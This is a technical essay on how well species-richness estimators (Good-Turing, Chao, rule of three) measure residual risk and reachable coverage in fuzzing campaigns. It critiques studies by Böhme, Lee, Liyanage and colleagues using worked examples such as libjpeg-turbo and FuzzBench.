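Chao's estimate can fall far below the true number of unseen items. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) sorts 15 answers by a language model to the same question into six meanings, three of which appeared once and two twice. Its test assumes that 21 more meanings exist, each with a 1% chance of appearing. Chao's formula gives only $3^2/4=2.25$ unseen meanings. The paper describes this as too high, comparing it with the single new meaning expected in the next five answers. But Chao's formula estimates the total number of unseen meanings, and 2.25 is about a ninth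 of the assumed 21.

### The libjpeg-turbo campaign

Böhme published enough numbers from this campaign to follow both estimates over a week.

| | 12 hours | 24 hours | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million | 973 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,090 | 5,392 |
| Singletons | 447 | 95 | – |
| Doubletons | 70 | 42 | – |
| Estimated discovery probability | $7.0\cdot10^{-6}$ | $7.6\cdot10^{-7}$ | – |
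| Estimated unseen paths | 1,427 | 107 | 16 |
| Estimated total | 6,371 | about 5,200 | 5,408 |

The discovery probability helps testers decide when to stop. After 12 hours it implied a new path every 142,000 inputs, or about every minute and a half, and after 24 hours one every 1.3 million inputs, or every 15 minutes. AFL found about 150 paths in the second 12 hours. It would have found about 450 at the 12-hour rate and about 50 at the 24-hour rate, so the result is consistent with a rate that fell from one to the other. AFL's display shows the time since the last find, which would have suggested that finds were speeding up.

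The estimated total was less reliable. After 12 hours, the estimate was 6,371 reachable paths, of which AFL seemed to have found 77.6%. A week later the estimate was 5,408, so the earlier figure, which was supposed to be a minimum, had been almost 1,000 too high.

Chao's formula gives a minimum only on average, so some of the drop could be chance. But random variation in 447 singletons and 70 doubletons would move the estimate by only around 220 in either direction. The main reason is probably that the formula assumes fixed odds, while AFL is a greybox fuzzer, so its odds change as it runs. Just before the sixth hour, its total seemed to be levelling off at around 3,000 paths. AFL then reached new code and quickly found many more.

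Such a surge inflates the number of singletons. AFL may have been able to reach a new path only during the last few million inputs, so it had little time to reach it again. The formula nevertheless treats the path as one that turned up once in 63.6 million tries. Because the formula squares $f_1$, doubling the number of singletons quadruples the estimate of unseen paths.

Results from the next 12 hours confirm that the odds had changed. If they had been fixed, the counts at 12 hours would imply at least 370 new paths and about 650 or more singletons by hour 24. AFL found only about 150 new paths, and the number of singletons fell to 95.

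The estimate at 24 hours, by contrast, was too low. It put the total at about 5,200 paths, and AFL went on to find 5,392. This is consistent with the estimate being a minimum, but a tester who stopped when the display showed "98% complete" would have missed about 300 paths rather than the estimated 107.

Choosing another formula wouldn't reliably have helped. The simplest alternative Böhme lists, the first-order jackknife, assumes as many unseen species as singletons. After 12 hours it gives 5,391, one less than the number AFL had found by the end of the week. The close match was luck, because after 24 hours the same formula gives about 5,190, which is 200 too low.

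### What does a campaign without crashes prove?

If the species are bugs and the fuzzer has found none, there are no singletons, so the Good-Turing estimate of the residual risk is zero, which is clearly too optimistic. Böhme uses paths as the species instead. If nothing has crashed, every crashing path is still undiscovered, so the chance of a crash on the next input can't exceed the chance of a new path. After 12 hours of the libjpeg-turbo campaign, that limit was about $7\cdot10^{-6}$, or one input in 142,000.

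There is a simpler limit, known as the rule of three. If each input crashes the program with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent inputs all run without a crash is about $e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. With 95% confidence, a tester who has seen no crash can therefore conclude that

$$p\le\frac3n$$

For 63.6 million inputs, this limit is $4.7\cdot10^{-8}$, or one in 21 million. It is about 150 times lower than the Good-Turing limit, which counts every new path as a possible crash even though most new paths are harmless.

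If the inputs are independent and the only question is whether the next one will crash the program, counting paths makes the estimate worse. Böhme argues, however, that his framework estimates residual risk more accurately than older methods because it uses information about species. One older method, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of a failure at $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ runs without one. In Böhme's example, the Good-Turing estimate is 447 times higher than Laplace's because there were 447 singletons.

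The rule of three applies to a single kind of event chosen in advance, such as "any crash". *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for criteria that a repeated search has not found, and concludes, at a chosen confidence level, that all of them are rarer than the limit. That conclusion is too strong if there are many such criteria. Suppose 1,000 species each have a $3/n$ chance of appearing in any one input. Each has about a 5% chance of not appearing in $n$ inputs, so about 50 of them will be missed even though none is rarer than the limit.

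The rule of three also assumes that every input has the same chance of causing a crash, which is a more serious problem for fuzzing. A greybox fuzzer might try ten million inputs that all fail a check without a crash, then get past the check and save the successful input as a seed. Suppose one in 10,000 of its inputs now crashes the program. Just after the fuzzer passes the check, the rule would still put the risk at no more than three in ten million, over 300 times too low. The first ten million inputs never reached the code behind the check, so they provide no evidence about crashes there.

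Good-Turing has the same weakness, but its estimate changes once the fuzzer gets past the check. If the first 1,000 inputs beyond the check reach 200 new paths once each, the estimate rises by 200 in ten million, or $2\cdot10^{-5}$. That is still much too low, since a fifth of those inputs reached new paths. Neither method gives any warning before the fuzzer gets past the check, when the chance of a crash on the next input is tiny.

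Böhme replies that the problem fades, because a greybox fuzzer changes its odds of generating each input only when it finds something. As finds become rarer, it behaves more like a blackbox fuzzer with a fixed set of seeds. This is true in the long run, but a tester can't tell during a campaign whether the long run has begun. In the libxml2 campaigns, finds sped up again after a long stretch that had fitted a straight line almost perfectly. The size of the resulting errors on real fuzzers has to be measured by experiment.

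### Whose inputs?

These estimates cover only the inputs that the fuzzer can generate, so libjpeg-turbo may have many more paths than the 5,408 estimated for AFL. Böhme compares this to a light trap in a forest where some insects ignore light. Most fuzzers also don't vary the operating system or the date, so the estimates don't cover a bug that appears only on 29 February. Similarly, a red team's results are a sample of only the prompts that this team would write.

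The estimates don't work for some tools, such as whitebox fuzzers. A whitebox fuzzer works out a separate input for each path, so almost every path it finds is a singleton. Good-Turing would therefore put the discovery probability near 100% until the tool ran out of paths.

Users sample a program differently from any fuzzer. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that ten bugs behind an obscure menu affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. They therefore propose applying $f_1/n$ to beta testers' reports, which would estimate the share of users who will encounter a bug that nobody has reported yet. This method works only if the data record every encounter, including repeats. A bug tracker that merges duplicates lists each bug once, so every bug appears to have been seen only once.

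They also claim that the estimate automatically covers bugs hidden behind other bugs, because only users who get past the first bug can reach the second. This is true of the version the beta testers used, but developers fix the bugs they know about before release. Suppose a crash at sign-in stops 30% of users, and a second bug would stop the same users one screen later. The first bug has hundreds of reports, so it isn't a singleton and adds nothing to the estimate. Once developers fix it, 30% of users hit a bug that the estimate didn't include. The fuzz blockers in OSS-Fuzz hide other bugs in the same way.

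### Why is there no maximum?

A program could contain any number of bugs too rare to show up in testing. Suppose libjpeg-turbo had a million more paths, each reached by one input in $10^{15}$ on average. AFL would have a 94% chance of missing all of them in 63.6 million inputs. If it did, its counts would be the same whether the total was about 5,400 paths or more than a million. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, conclude that nobody can estimate the total number of species without assuming something about how common each one is, however large the sample.

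The discovery probability doesn't have this problem, because a species too rare to show up in the sample is also unlikely to show up on the next input. The million extra paths together would raise the probability by only one in a billion. A blackbox tester can therefore set an upper bound on residual risk but not on the number of bugs.

Estimates of the total number of species usually assume that every species has a probability of at least $1/k$. If each input belongs to one species, there can be at most $k$ species, because their probabilities add up to 1. Orlitsky and colleagues cite proofs that a tester can then estimate the total closely from a sample of the order of $k/\log k$, which is somewhat smaller than $k$. For a fair lottery or a deck of cards, $k$ is known, but the probability of triggering a bug has no such minimum. The crash in the "bad!" program has a probability of one in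 4.3 billion under blackbox fuzzing, and a check on a fifth character would make it 256 times less likely.

### How far ahead can one predict?

In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) distinguishes between how much one could discover in total, which a tester often doesn't need to know, and how much one will discover in a given time. The second is easier to estimate because species too rare to turn up in that time don't affect the answer.

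Corbet's question to Fisher was of this kind. In 1956, Good and a colleague, Toulmin, found a formula for it. If the new sample is $t$ times as large as the old one, the number of new species should be about

$$f_1t-f_2t^2+f_3t^3-f_4t^4+\dots$$

For two more years in Malaya, $t$ is 1 and the formula is just an alternating sum of Corbet's counts:

$$118-74+44-24+\dots-12+6=75$$

With fixed odds, this works well up to $t=1$, which doubles the total sample. Beyond that, the powers of $t$ multiply small random variations in the counts until they dominate the estimate. For four more years, $t$ is 2, and Corbet's table of species caught up to 15 times gives an estimate of 8,388 new species, although the table contains only 435. Leaving out the last column, which records six species caught 15 times each, changes the estimate to minus 188,220.

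Statisticians can stabilize the formula by giving less weight to its later terms. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that one such version works for a new sample up to roughly $\log n$ times the size of the old one, and that no method can predict much further for every possible set of odds. That multiple grows very slowly. It was 18 for the libjpeg-turbo campaign after 12 hours and 21 after a week, so 15 times as many inputs raised it by only about 15%.

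Even that range is generous for fuzzing, because the main guarantee measures the error relative to the number of new inputs. With another 63.6 million inputs, an error of 1% is 636,000 paths, and AFL found about 150. The paper also gives tighter limits that depend on how many species have appeared in the sample. The rule of thumb in ecology is to predict no further than double the sample, which means one more week for a fuzzer that has run for a week.

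Predicting further ahead requires an assumption about how the odds of rare species are distributed. Eriksson assumes a power law, under which the number of species found grows as a fixed power of the sample size. The exponent can be estimated from the sample as about $f_1/S(n)$, the share of found species that are singletons. Corbet had already noticed that this share seemed to stay constant as his collection grew.

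The result also helps distinguish the patterns of odds that a straight-line fit can't separate. For a blackbox fuzzer, $f_1/n$ follows the rate of discovery, so the number of singletons, $f_1$, follows that rate multiplied by $n$.

| Pattern of odds | Number of singletons as testing continues |
|---|---|
| Equally likely bugs | rises, then falls to zero |
| Even on a logarithmic scale | stays constant |
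| Rank law with $a=2$ | keeps growing, at half of all bugs found |

If the number of singletons, $f_1$, holds steady, the number of inputs needed to find each new bug is rising exponentially, and each doubling of the inputs should find about $0.69f_1$ new bugs. If $f_1$ keeps growing, the number of inputs needed is rising more slowly, and many more bugs can be found with a practical amount of testing. A tester can check this with a single campaign, but as with any such test, the counts would not reveal a separate group of much rarer bugs.

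For libjpeg-turbo, the power law did about as badly as Chao's formula. From the counts at 12 hours, it predicted about 1,380 new paths by the end of the week, but AFL found 448. From the counts at 24 hours, it predicted about 200, but AFL found about 300. The second forecast was closer than the 107 that Chao's formula predicted, but two forecasts from one greybox campaign are too few to favor either method.

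Prediction is even harder when a single input can reveal many species at once. Eriksson gives the example of a region where all the animals live in one cave. An expedition finds either all of them or none, and no earlier count can predict which. Eriksson's guarantees therefore require a limit on how many species one observation can reveal. That limit is two for the callers on a phone line and 15 for the cards in a pack. For the branches in a program, it could be thousands, because a single check can block access to all of them.

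### Can testing certify extreme reliability?

Even with fixed odds and realistic inputs, *n* tests can't show that failures are much rarer than about one in *n*. This limit matters most for safety-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that some such systems had to have a failure probability below $10^{-9}$ per hour. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take 342 years.

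Laplace's rule leads to the same conclusion. After $n$ hours without a failure, it gives the program about an even chance of running another $n$ hours without one. A year without a failure is therefore reasonable evidence about the following year, but almost none about the next thousand years.

These requirements prompted Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, to argue that people often demanded software reliability near or beyond what anyone could achieve, and even more often beyond what anyone could demonstrate. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, wrote that it was still impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software went into operation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of the safety standard IEC 61508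 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems, but also recognises that showing extreme reliability this way is very difficult.

Part of this argument now looks dated because fuzzers can run so many inputs. Böhme quotes a prediction from the 1990s that reliability beyond 100 million runs without failure was "likely to remain forever untestable". AFL passed that number of runs on libjpeg-turbo within a day. By 2018, OSS-Fuzz was running about ten trillion inputs a day on some 50 projects, or around 200 billion per project. If a blackbox fuzzer ran 200 billion inputs without a crash, the upper bound on the chance that any one input causes a crash would be about one in 70 billion.

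But that limit is per fuzzer input, and the requirement was per hour of use. Fuzzers are fast because they run short, separate inputs, most of them malformed. An hour of flight control is one long sequence of sensor readings and commands, and a fault may appear only after a particular series of them. Simulating flight faster than real time would help, but a simulation of 342,000 years of flying would need to produce rare weather, worn sensors and pilot errors about as often as they really happen. It would also need a way to recognise a wrong output, because the most dangerous failure may not crash the program.

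## How accurate are the estimates for real fuzzers?

For a blackbox fuzzer, the best estimate of the discovery probability is within about 10% to 50% of the true value on large programs. Most testers use greybox fuzzers, and for those no published estimator is reliably within a factor of ten. Estimates of how much code a fuzzer can reach tend to be too low.

### How a saved input spoils the estimate

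Suppose a fuzzer has tried a million inputs on the program that crashes on "bad!", and the last of them was "bad?". A greybox fuzzer saves "bad?" because it got past the third check. If the fuzzer now mutates only that seed, changing one random character to a random value, the next input has a 1 in 1,024 chance of causing the crash, as Böhme (2023) points out.

If earlier inputs had run all the other code at least twice, the code behind the third check is the only singleton, and the Good-Turing estimate is one in a million. The actual chance of a crash is 1 in 1,024, so the estimate is about 1,000 times too low. A quarter of the mutations of "bad?" change only the last character and so run the same code again. After about four more inputs, that code is therefore no longer a singleton, and the estimate drops to zero even though the chance of a crash hasn't changed.

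The formula treats the million inputs as a fair sample of the inputs the fuzzer will generate next, but the fuzzer generated almost all of them before it had the seed that matters. Researchers call the resulting error adaptive bias.

In 2018, Böhme reported from a preliminary study that the estimators worked well even for a fuzzer that adapts. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially understate the risk in greybox campaigns. They warn that an engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk.

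If the estimated discovery probability is too low, the fuzzing time needed to reach it can increase by a much larger factor than the error. When the estimate is 100 times too low and the discovery probability falls as $1/n$, the fuzzer needs 100 times as many inputs to bring the true value down to the estimate. If the probability falls only as $1/\sqrt n$, the fuzzer needs 10,000 times as many.

### Does adaptive bias fade?

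*Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021), a doctoral paper on the same work, describes a proof that adaptive bias shrinks as the campaign goes on. The proof uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The idea is that if a fuzzer picks its seeds equally often, the second seed it acquires gets half of all the mutations, while the 1,001st gets only about 0.1%, so each new seed changes the overall mix of inputs less than the last one did.

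This is less reassuring for rare bugs. Suppose one in 1,000 mutations of that 1,001st seed triggers a bug that was practically out of reach before. The overall mix has hardly changed, but the chance of triggering the bug has risen from almost nothing to about one in a million per input. That is ten times the limit for someone who wants to keep the risk below one in ten million.

Liyanage also found that the discovery probability falls roughly along a straight line when plotted against the number of inputs on logarithmic scales. Lines fitted to the first 10,000 inputs of campaigns with a billion inputs had an R² above 97% for most programs. If this score compares the extended line with measurements spread evenly over the whole logarithmic range, and the probability falls roughly as $1/n$, the typical error is a little under a factor of two, which would be excellent for a forecast so far ahead.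 But a line fitted early can't predict a change of slope like the one in the 90-day libxml2 campaigns.

### New code comes in groups

The Good-Turing estimate can also be much too high, because one input often runs a lot of new code at once. Lee and Böhme (2025) illustrate this in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* with an imaginary program. Most inputs go through a part where each path runs 20 to 30 blocks of code, but a few enter another part where each path runs about 1,000.

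After 99 inputs, four blocks are singletons, so the estimate is 4/99, or 0.04. The 100th input enters the rare part for the first time and raises the number of singletons to 1,021. The estimate jumps to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme's own estimator counts the inputs that ran at least one singleton, instead of counting the singletons:

$$\hat U=\frac{\text{inputs that ran at least one singleton}}{n}$$

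Three of the 100 inputs did, so the estimate is 0.03. At the 190th input, the fuzzer enters the rare part again by a partly different path. Good-Turing then gives 8.07, and the new estimator gives 0.02.

An estimate of 10.21 can make sense as a coverage rate. If one input in 100 enters the rare part and finds 1,000 new blocks there, the average input finds about ten. Lee and Böhme say that Good-Turing assumes blocks are independent, but expected numbers add up whether or not they are, so finding blocks in groups doesn't bias the estimated coverage rate. It does make the estimate vary more, and it widens the gap between the expected number of new blocks and the chance of finding at least one.

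The statisticians Ma and Chao invented this way of counting for data in which species appear together. Using it directly for fuzzing would require recording every block that every input ran, which is impractical at thousands of inputs a second.

Lee and Böhme found a way to store only the current singletons, grouped by the input that ran them. When a later input runs one of these blocks again, the fuzzer removes the block from its group. When an input runs new blocks, the fuzzer puts them in a new group. The formula uses the number of groups that still contain a block. Lee and Böhme also proved that the fuzzer can ignore many blocks, such as one that always runs together with one of the blocks after it. Ignoring them cut the number of blocks to track by 43% on average.

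### The test on eight programs

Lee and Böhme tested both estimators on eight programs from FuzzBench, Google's collection for comparing fuzzers. They ran AFL++ with its coverage feedback switched off, which makes it a blackbox fuzzer, and repeated each 24-hour campaign 20 times. They found the true discovery probability at a given moment by doubling the number of inputs tried and counting how many of the added inputs ran code that the earlier ones had missed.

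The table lists the programs from largest to smallest and gives the average errors as percentages of the true value.

| Program | True discovery probability | Good-Turing error | New estimator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| libxml2 | $3.0\cdot10^{-4}$ | 71% | 11% |
| SQLite | $1.0\cdot10^{-4}$ | 850% | 14% |
| FreeType | $5.4\cdot10^{-5}$ | 385% | 20% |
| libjpeg | $2.3\cdot10^{-6}$ | 209% | 46% |
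| libpcap | $2.8\cdot10^{-8}$ | 1,587% | 471% |
| libpng | $1.8\cdot10^{-6}$ | 162% | 110% |
| jsoncpp | $1.9\cdot10^{-7}$ | 126% | 94% |
| zlib | $3.6\cdot10^{-7}$ | 255% | 148% |

The new estimator's median error was about a fifth of Good-Turing's. It helped most with the four largest programs, where an input runs long chains of blocks. In one 24-hour run on the font library FreeType, AFL++ had 425 singletons, but they came from only 59 inputs. When AFL++ then tried as many more inputs as it had in the whole run, 58 of them ran new code.

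On small programs, the main problem is too little data. Six hours into one libpng run, there were nine singletons, each from a different input, so the two estimates were identical. Only one later input found anything new. Nine events are too few for a very precise estimate, however they are counted.

The errors matter most to someone deciding when to stop testing. With SQLite, the discovery probability fell to one in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. A tester using the new estimator would have stopped after 7.2 minutes, and one using Good-Turing after almost six hours. The probability fell to one in 10,000 after about 5.5 hours. The new estimate reached that threshold after about 5.8 hours, but the Good-Turing estimate was still above it after 24. Lee and Böhme conclude that Good-Turing wastes seven times as much testing time as their estimator.

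One of the stopping times is almost certainly wrong. The discovery probability for libpcap supposedly fell to one in 100 million after 1.6 minutes, which made both estimators look many hours late. But at about 5,400 inputs a second, the fuzzer had tried only half a million inputs by then, far too few to measure a probability that small. Lee and Böhme replaced measured values of zero with the smallest nonzero value from the campaign, which probably explains the 1.6-minute figure.

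### Why both findings can be true

Good-Turing made greybox campaigns look too safe and blackbox campaigns look too risky. These findings are compatible because the errors have different causes. With the coverage feedback off, the fuzzer's odds stayed fixed, so there was no adaptive bias and only the error from grouped code remained. A greybox campaign has both errors, with adaptive bias lowering the risk estimate and grouped code raising it.

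The two errors are unlikely to cancel. For example, if the new code comes in groups of 20 blocks, the first error makes the estimate 20 times too high. If a new seed has also just made discoveries 100 times more likely than they were for most of the campaign, the second error makes it 100 times too low. Together, they make the estimate five times too low. With groups of 1,000 blocks, it would be ten times too high.

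The balance can also shift within a few seconds. The first input to get past a check may add hundreds of singletons and make the estimate far too high. The fuzzer then mutates that input and quickly runs most of the same blocks again, so the singletons disappear, even though the chance of finding more code behind the check may have barely changed.

### Corrections for greybox fuzzing

Böhme and colleagues proposed two kinds of correction in 2021, and Lee and Böhme later compared one of each. The Reset estimator counts singletons only among inputs since the fuzzer last saved a seed, because the odds have been constant since then. The Mean Local estimator makes a separate Good-Turing estimate for each seed and averages them:

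$$\hat U=\sum_t q_t\,\frac{f_1^{(t)}}{n_t}$$

Here $q_t$ is the probability that the fuzzer picks seed $t$ next, $n_t$ is the number of inputs it has made from that seed, and $f_1^{(t)}$ is the number of singletons among them. If a seed has no singletons, its estimate is $1/(n_t+2)$, which never falls to zero. After 100 fruitless mutations of "bad?", the estimate is 1 in 102. That is ten times the true chance of a crash, but a tester who uses it will not stop too early.

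Lee and Böhme ran both on the same eight programs with coverage feedback on, along with a version of Mean Local that counts groups of singletons. They report average errors on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts into factors.

| Program | Reset: too low by | Mean Local: too high by | Mean Local with groups: too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| libxml2 | 100 | 76 | 15 |
| SQLite | 180 | 28 | 2.3 |
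| FreeType | 310 | 30 | 10 |
| libjpeg | 7,400 | 38 | 22 |
| libpcap | 195,000 | 13 | 11 |
| libpng | 29,000 | 45 | 42 |
| jsoncpp | 1,200 | 740 | 680 |
| zlib | 8,500 | 600 | 600 |

Taken at face value, the Reset estimator is dangerous, and Mean Local is safe but very wasteful. Lee and Böhme attribute much of Mean Local's error to new seeds. A seed that the fuzzer hasn't yet mutated gets an estimate of at least 50%, and a few such seeds can dominate the average.

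But the "true" values in this test can't be the chance that the next input finds new code. Their average for libpcap is 1.95%, or about one input in 50. At the speed of the blackbox runs, a fuzzer tries almost 470 million inputs a day, so it would make about nine million discoveries in a program with only 14,355 blocks. Even a fuzzer 100 times slower would have to make about 90,000 discoveries, which is still more than the number of blocks.

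The likely cause is the way they measured the true value. Suppose the fuzzer gets past a check just after the moment in question and saves the input as a seed. It may then run the code behind the check millions of times, and each run counts as reaching code that was undiscovered at that moment. This count is a fair measure when the odds stay fixed, but with a greybox fuzzer it also reflects what the fuzzer learns afterwards. The true chance that the next input reaches undiscovered code must be much lower than the measured value, so the Reset estimator could be far closer to the true chance than it appears in the table, and Mean Local could be even further above it.

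The Reset estimator may also be at a disadvantage because Lee and Böhme's printed formula divides the number of singletons since the last reset by the number of inputs in the whole campaign. If their software did the same, the estimates were bound to be much too low. The later results don't support the 2021 claim by Böhme and colleagues that engineers could use the corrected estimators to decide "with confidence" when to stop.

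### Forecasting the coverage rate

A tester may care more about what another week of fuzzing would find than about the next input. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to forecast the coverage rate by turning parts of a greybox campaign into something like blackbox campaigns.

They divide the campaign into intervals and record which branches the fuzzer covered in each one. For each moment $t$, they use only the intervals from $t^{1-\alpha}$ to $t$. This drops the early part of the campaign, when the odds differed most from those at $t$. In one example they set $\alpha$ to 0.3, which would drop roughly the first day of a week divided into 15-minute intervals.

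Next they shuffle the intervals in this window. Suppose the fuzzer first reached a branch on the fifth day and has covered it regularly since. Shuffling spreads the branch's appearances over the whole window, as if the fuzzer had always had the same chance of reaching it. The researchers then estimate the coverage rate at each point in the shuffled record, repeat this for many windows, fit a straight line to all the estimates on logarithmic scales, and extend the line to get the forecast.

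Shuffling doesn't change how often each branch appears in the window, so it leaves the final number of singletons unchanged and can't correct the estimate of the current rate. It does smooth the history, which gives the line a steadier slope.

They tested this on five programs, with 30 week-long campaigns for each. For four of the five, the new method's error was at least ten times smaller than that of an older method from ecology. The advantage was greatest for long forecasts, up to three times the length of the campaign so far. They also used both methods to predict when the coverage rate would fall to a chosen level. For three programs, the actual rate at the time predicted by the new method was significantly closer to that level, by 35% to 77%, than the rate at the time predicted by the older one.

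The tenfold improvement may be due more to flaws in the older method than to the shuffling. As printed in the paper, the older method's formula gives the total number of new branches over the whole forecast period, which grows with the length of the period, instead of the rate at the end. If the comparison used that formula, the older method was easy to beat. Even the correct version assumes that all unseen branches are equally likely, which makes the forecast rate fall much too fast when some are far rarer than others. The straight line would beat either version, whether or not the shuffling helps. A cleaner test would compare straight lines fitted to shuffled and unshuffled data.

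### How much code can the fuzzer reach?

Estimates of the total are harder still, partly because nobody knows the right answer for a large program. In *Reachable Coverage* (2023), Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues tried to find it by examining week-long campaigns with 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, which had taken more than a century of processor time. With time on a logarithmic scale, coverage levelled off in only one program, jsoncpp. In 22 of the others it rose in a straight line from the start, which is further evidence that coverage grows with the logarithm of time.

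Analysing the code without running it didn't give them the answer either. OSS-Fuzz uses a tool called Fuzz Introspector to work out which functions a fuzzer can reach. In most of the 138 projects they checked, the fuzzer had covered more functions than the tool listed as reachable. Yet in most projects it also hadn't covered 30% or more of the listed functions. The list omitted functions that the fuzzer could reach, and probably included others that it couldn't.

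They then tested seven estimators of species richness, including Chao's. The jackknife estimators had the smallest bias and varied least when the total was known. When it wasn't known, every estimator predicted false peaks, meaning the fuzzer reached the estimated total and kept finding more.

We should expect false peaks when coverage grows with the logarithm of time. If the branches' odds of being reached are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the number of singletons stays constant at $f_1$ and the number of doubletons at $f_1/2$. Chao's formula and the simplest jackknife then both estimate that $f_1$ branches remain unseen. But making the campaign $m$ times as long finds $f_1\ln m$ more branches, so the fuzzer passes the estimated total once the campaign is about 2.7 times its original length. A new estimate at that point would again be $f_1$ unseen branches, and would again be too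 low.

### Stopping when singletons equal doubletons

Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, describe a more recent proposal to wait until the estimate can be trusted. The tester fuzzes until $f_1=f_2$, estimates the total coverage at that point, and continues until the fuzzer reaches that estimate. The researchers who proposed this rule suggest that coverage feedback adds little by then, so adaptive bias should be small. They also proved that, if all species are equally likely, the number of unseen species can't exceed $f_1$ from that point on.

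The equally likely case is easy to check. If each species has turned up $\lambda$ times on average, the expected numbers seen zero times, once and twice are in the proportions

$$1:\lambda:\tfrac12\lambda^2$$

The numbers of singletons and doubletons are equal when $\lambda$ is 2. About 14% of the species are then still unseen and 27% are singletons, so the number of singletons is a safe upper limit on the number of unseen species.

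The rule works less well for other patterns of odds. If the odds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, there are twice as many singletons as doubletons as long as rarer species remain. Under a rank law with $a=2$, there are four times as many. In Böhme and Falk's simulation, the two counts would become equal only after about 4.3 billion inputs, when around ten of the 1,000 species were left. The estimate would be reliable by then, but few people would still need it. In the libjpeg-turbo campaign, AFL had 6.4 times as many singletons as doubletons after 12 hours and 2.3 times as many after 24.

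A tester who follows the rule can also stop far too early. In the program with 50 bugs each triggered by one input in a thousand and 50 each triggered by one in a billion, the fuzzer should have about 14 singletons and 14 doubletons after 2,000 inputs. The tester would then estimate that at most 14 bugs remain unseen, when the real number is about 57. Attanayake and colleagues accept that someone could construct programs on which the rule fails, but note that its supporters expect such programs to be rare.

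Equality is also a poor test for adaptive bias. A fuzzer stuck at a check keeps running the same code, so its singletons steadily become doubletons and then more common species. The two numbers may meet just before the fuzzer gets past the check and its odds change more than they have before.

### Programs with known totals

Two studies from the University of Sydney should provide better evidence. Both are registered reports, in which researchers publish their questions and methods before they have results. Neither team seems to have published results yet.

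Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, plan to test 12 estimators on artificial programs. They generate a random grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid, and convert it into a program that reads such texts. Each rule becomes a procedure, and each choice between rules becomes a branch. Because they build the program themselves, they know which parts an input can reach. They also add parts that no input can reach, so that an estimator that always counts the whole program as reachable will be wrong. They expect the true total to fall within each estimator's 90% confidence interval.

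These programs will have known answers, but the odds of reaching their branches may not resemble those in real software. A generated parser mostly checks the next character, while real programs also contain conditions such as a field that must equal 4,312 or a frame with 65,536 slices. The team may add conditions to make the parsers harder, and plans to check that their branching is as complex as in real programs. The estimates depend more on how the rare branches' odds are distributed than on how many branches there are.

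Their other check uses 32 real programs, whose totals they don't know. The 2023 study counted a branch as a singleton if the fuzzer covered it in only one 15-minute interval. The team will repeat the estimates with intervals of other lengths, such as an hour. This shouldn't make much difference if the odds of reaching each branch are fixed, because two chance visits to a rare branch in a week-long run seldom fall within the same hour. But a greybox fuzzer that has just saved a seed may visit a branch several times within an hour and then move on. Longer intervals would turn that branch into a singleton and change the estimate. Failing this check would be strong evidence against an estimator, but passing would mean less, because an estimator that misses a group of very rare branches will miss it with intervals of any length.

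Attanayake and colleagues will use artificial programs to test the $f_1=f_2$ rule. They will also run the same fuzzer from the same seeds, with and without coverage feedback, and check whether the estimated totals agree once the number of singletons equals the number of doubletons. Agreement would support the claim that adaptive bias has faded, although both estimates could still be too low.

### Is new coverage a fair stand-in for new bugs?

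All these tests measure how well an estimator predicts new code, but testers usually want to know about bugs. Lee and Böhme also ran blackbox campaigns on old versions of four programs in which the fuzzer could find bugs within a day. The fuzzer found about four to six bugs per program. They compared the estimated discovery probability with the chance of triggering one of the bugs the fuzzer hadn't yet found.

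| Program | Good-Turing: too high by | New estimator: too high by |
|---|---|---|
| File | 125 | 40 |
| Assimp | 1,090 | 54 |
| libxml2 | 1,190 | 109 |
| HarfBuzz | 3,560 | 349 |

Even the better estimator overstates the risk by a factor of 40 to 350, because most new code isn't faulty. The factor varies too much between programs for a tester to correct the estimate by dividing by a typical value. A discovery probability of one in a million could mean a bug risk of one in 40 million or one in 350 million, and perhaps a risk well outside that range, since the range comes from only four programs.

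Böhme and colleagues call the discovery probability an excellent upper bound on residual risk. That is true if triggering a bug counts as a discovery in itself, as it does in Böhme's framework, but not if only reaching new code counts. The web server's division by zero and the FFmpeg vulnerability were both in code that fuzzers had already run many times. When coverage has almost stopped growing, the chance of triggering a bug like these can be higher than the chance of reaching new code, so a low estimate of the latter does not bound the risk.

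Green Fuzzing, a 2023 proposal listed by Böhme's research group, MPI-SoftSec, tries to make coverage a better guide to bugs. It recommends stopping the fuzzer when it no longer covers more of the code that a model predicts to be vulnerable. This avoids spending days on harmless code, but it still counts a vulnerable line as tested once the fuzzer has run it.

A tester can estimate the risk of a crash on the next input without using coverage by temporarily stopping the fuzzer from saving seeds. Lee and Böhme did this in AFL++ with a single build setting. The chance of a crash then stays the same from one input to the next, so the rule of three applies directly to crashes. If three million inputs produce no crash, the tester can be 95% confident that the chance of a crash on the next input is below one in a million. Running that many inputs takes about half an hour at the speed of the libjpeg-turbo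 campaign. The bound covers only inputs generated from the fuzzer's current seeds, and only errors the fuzzer can detect.

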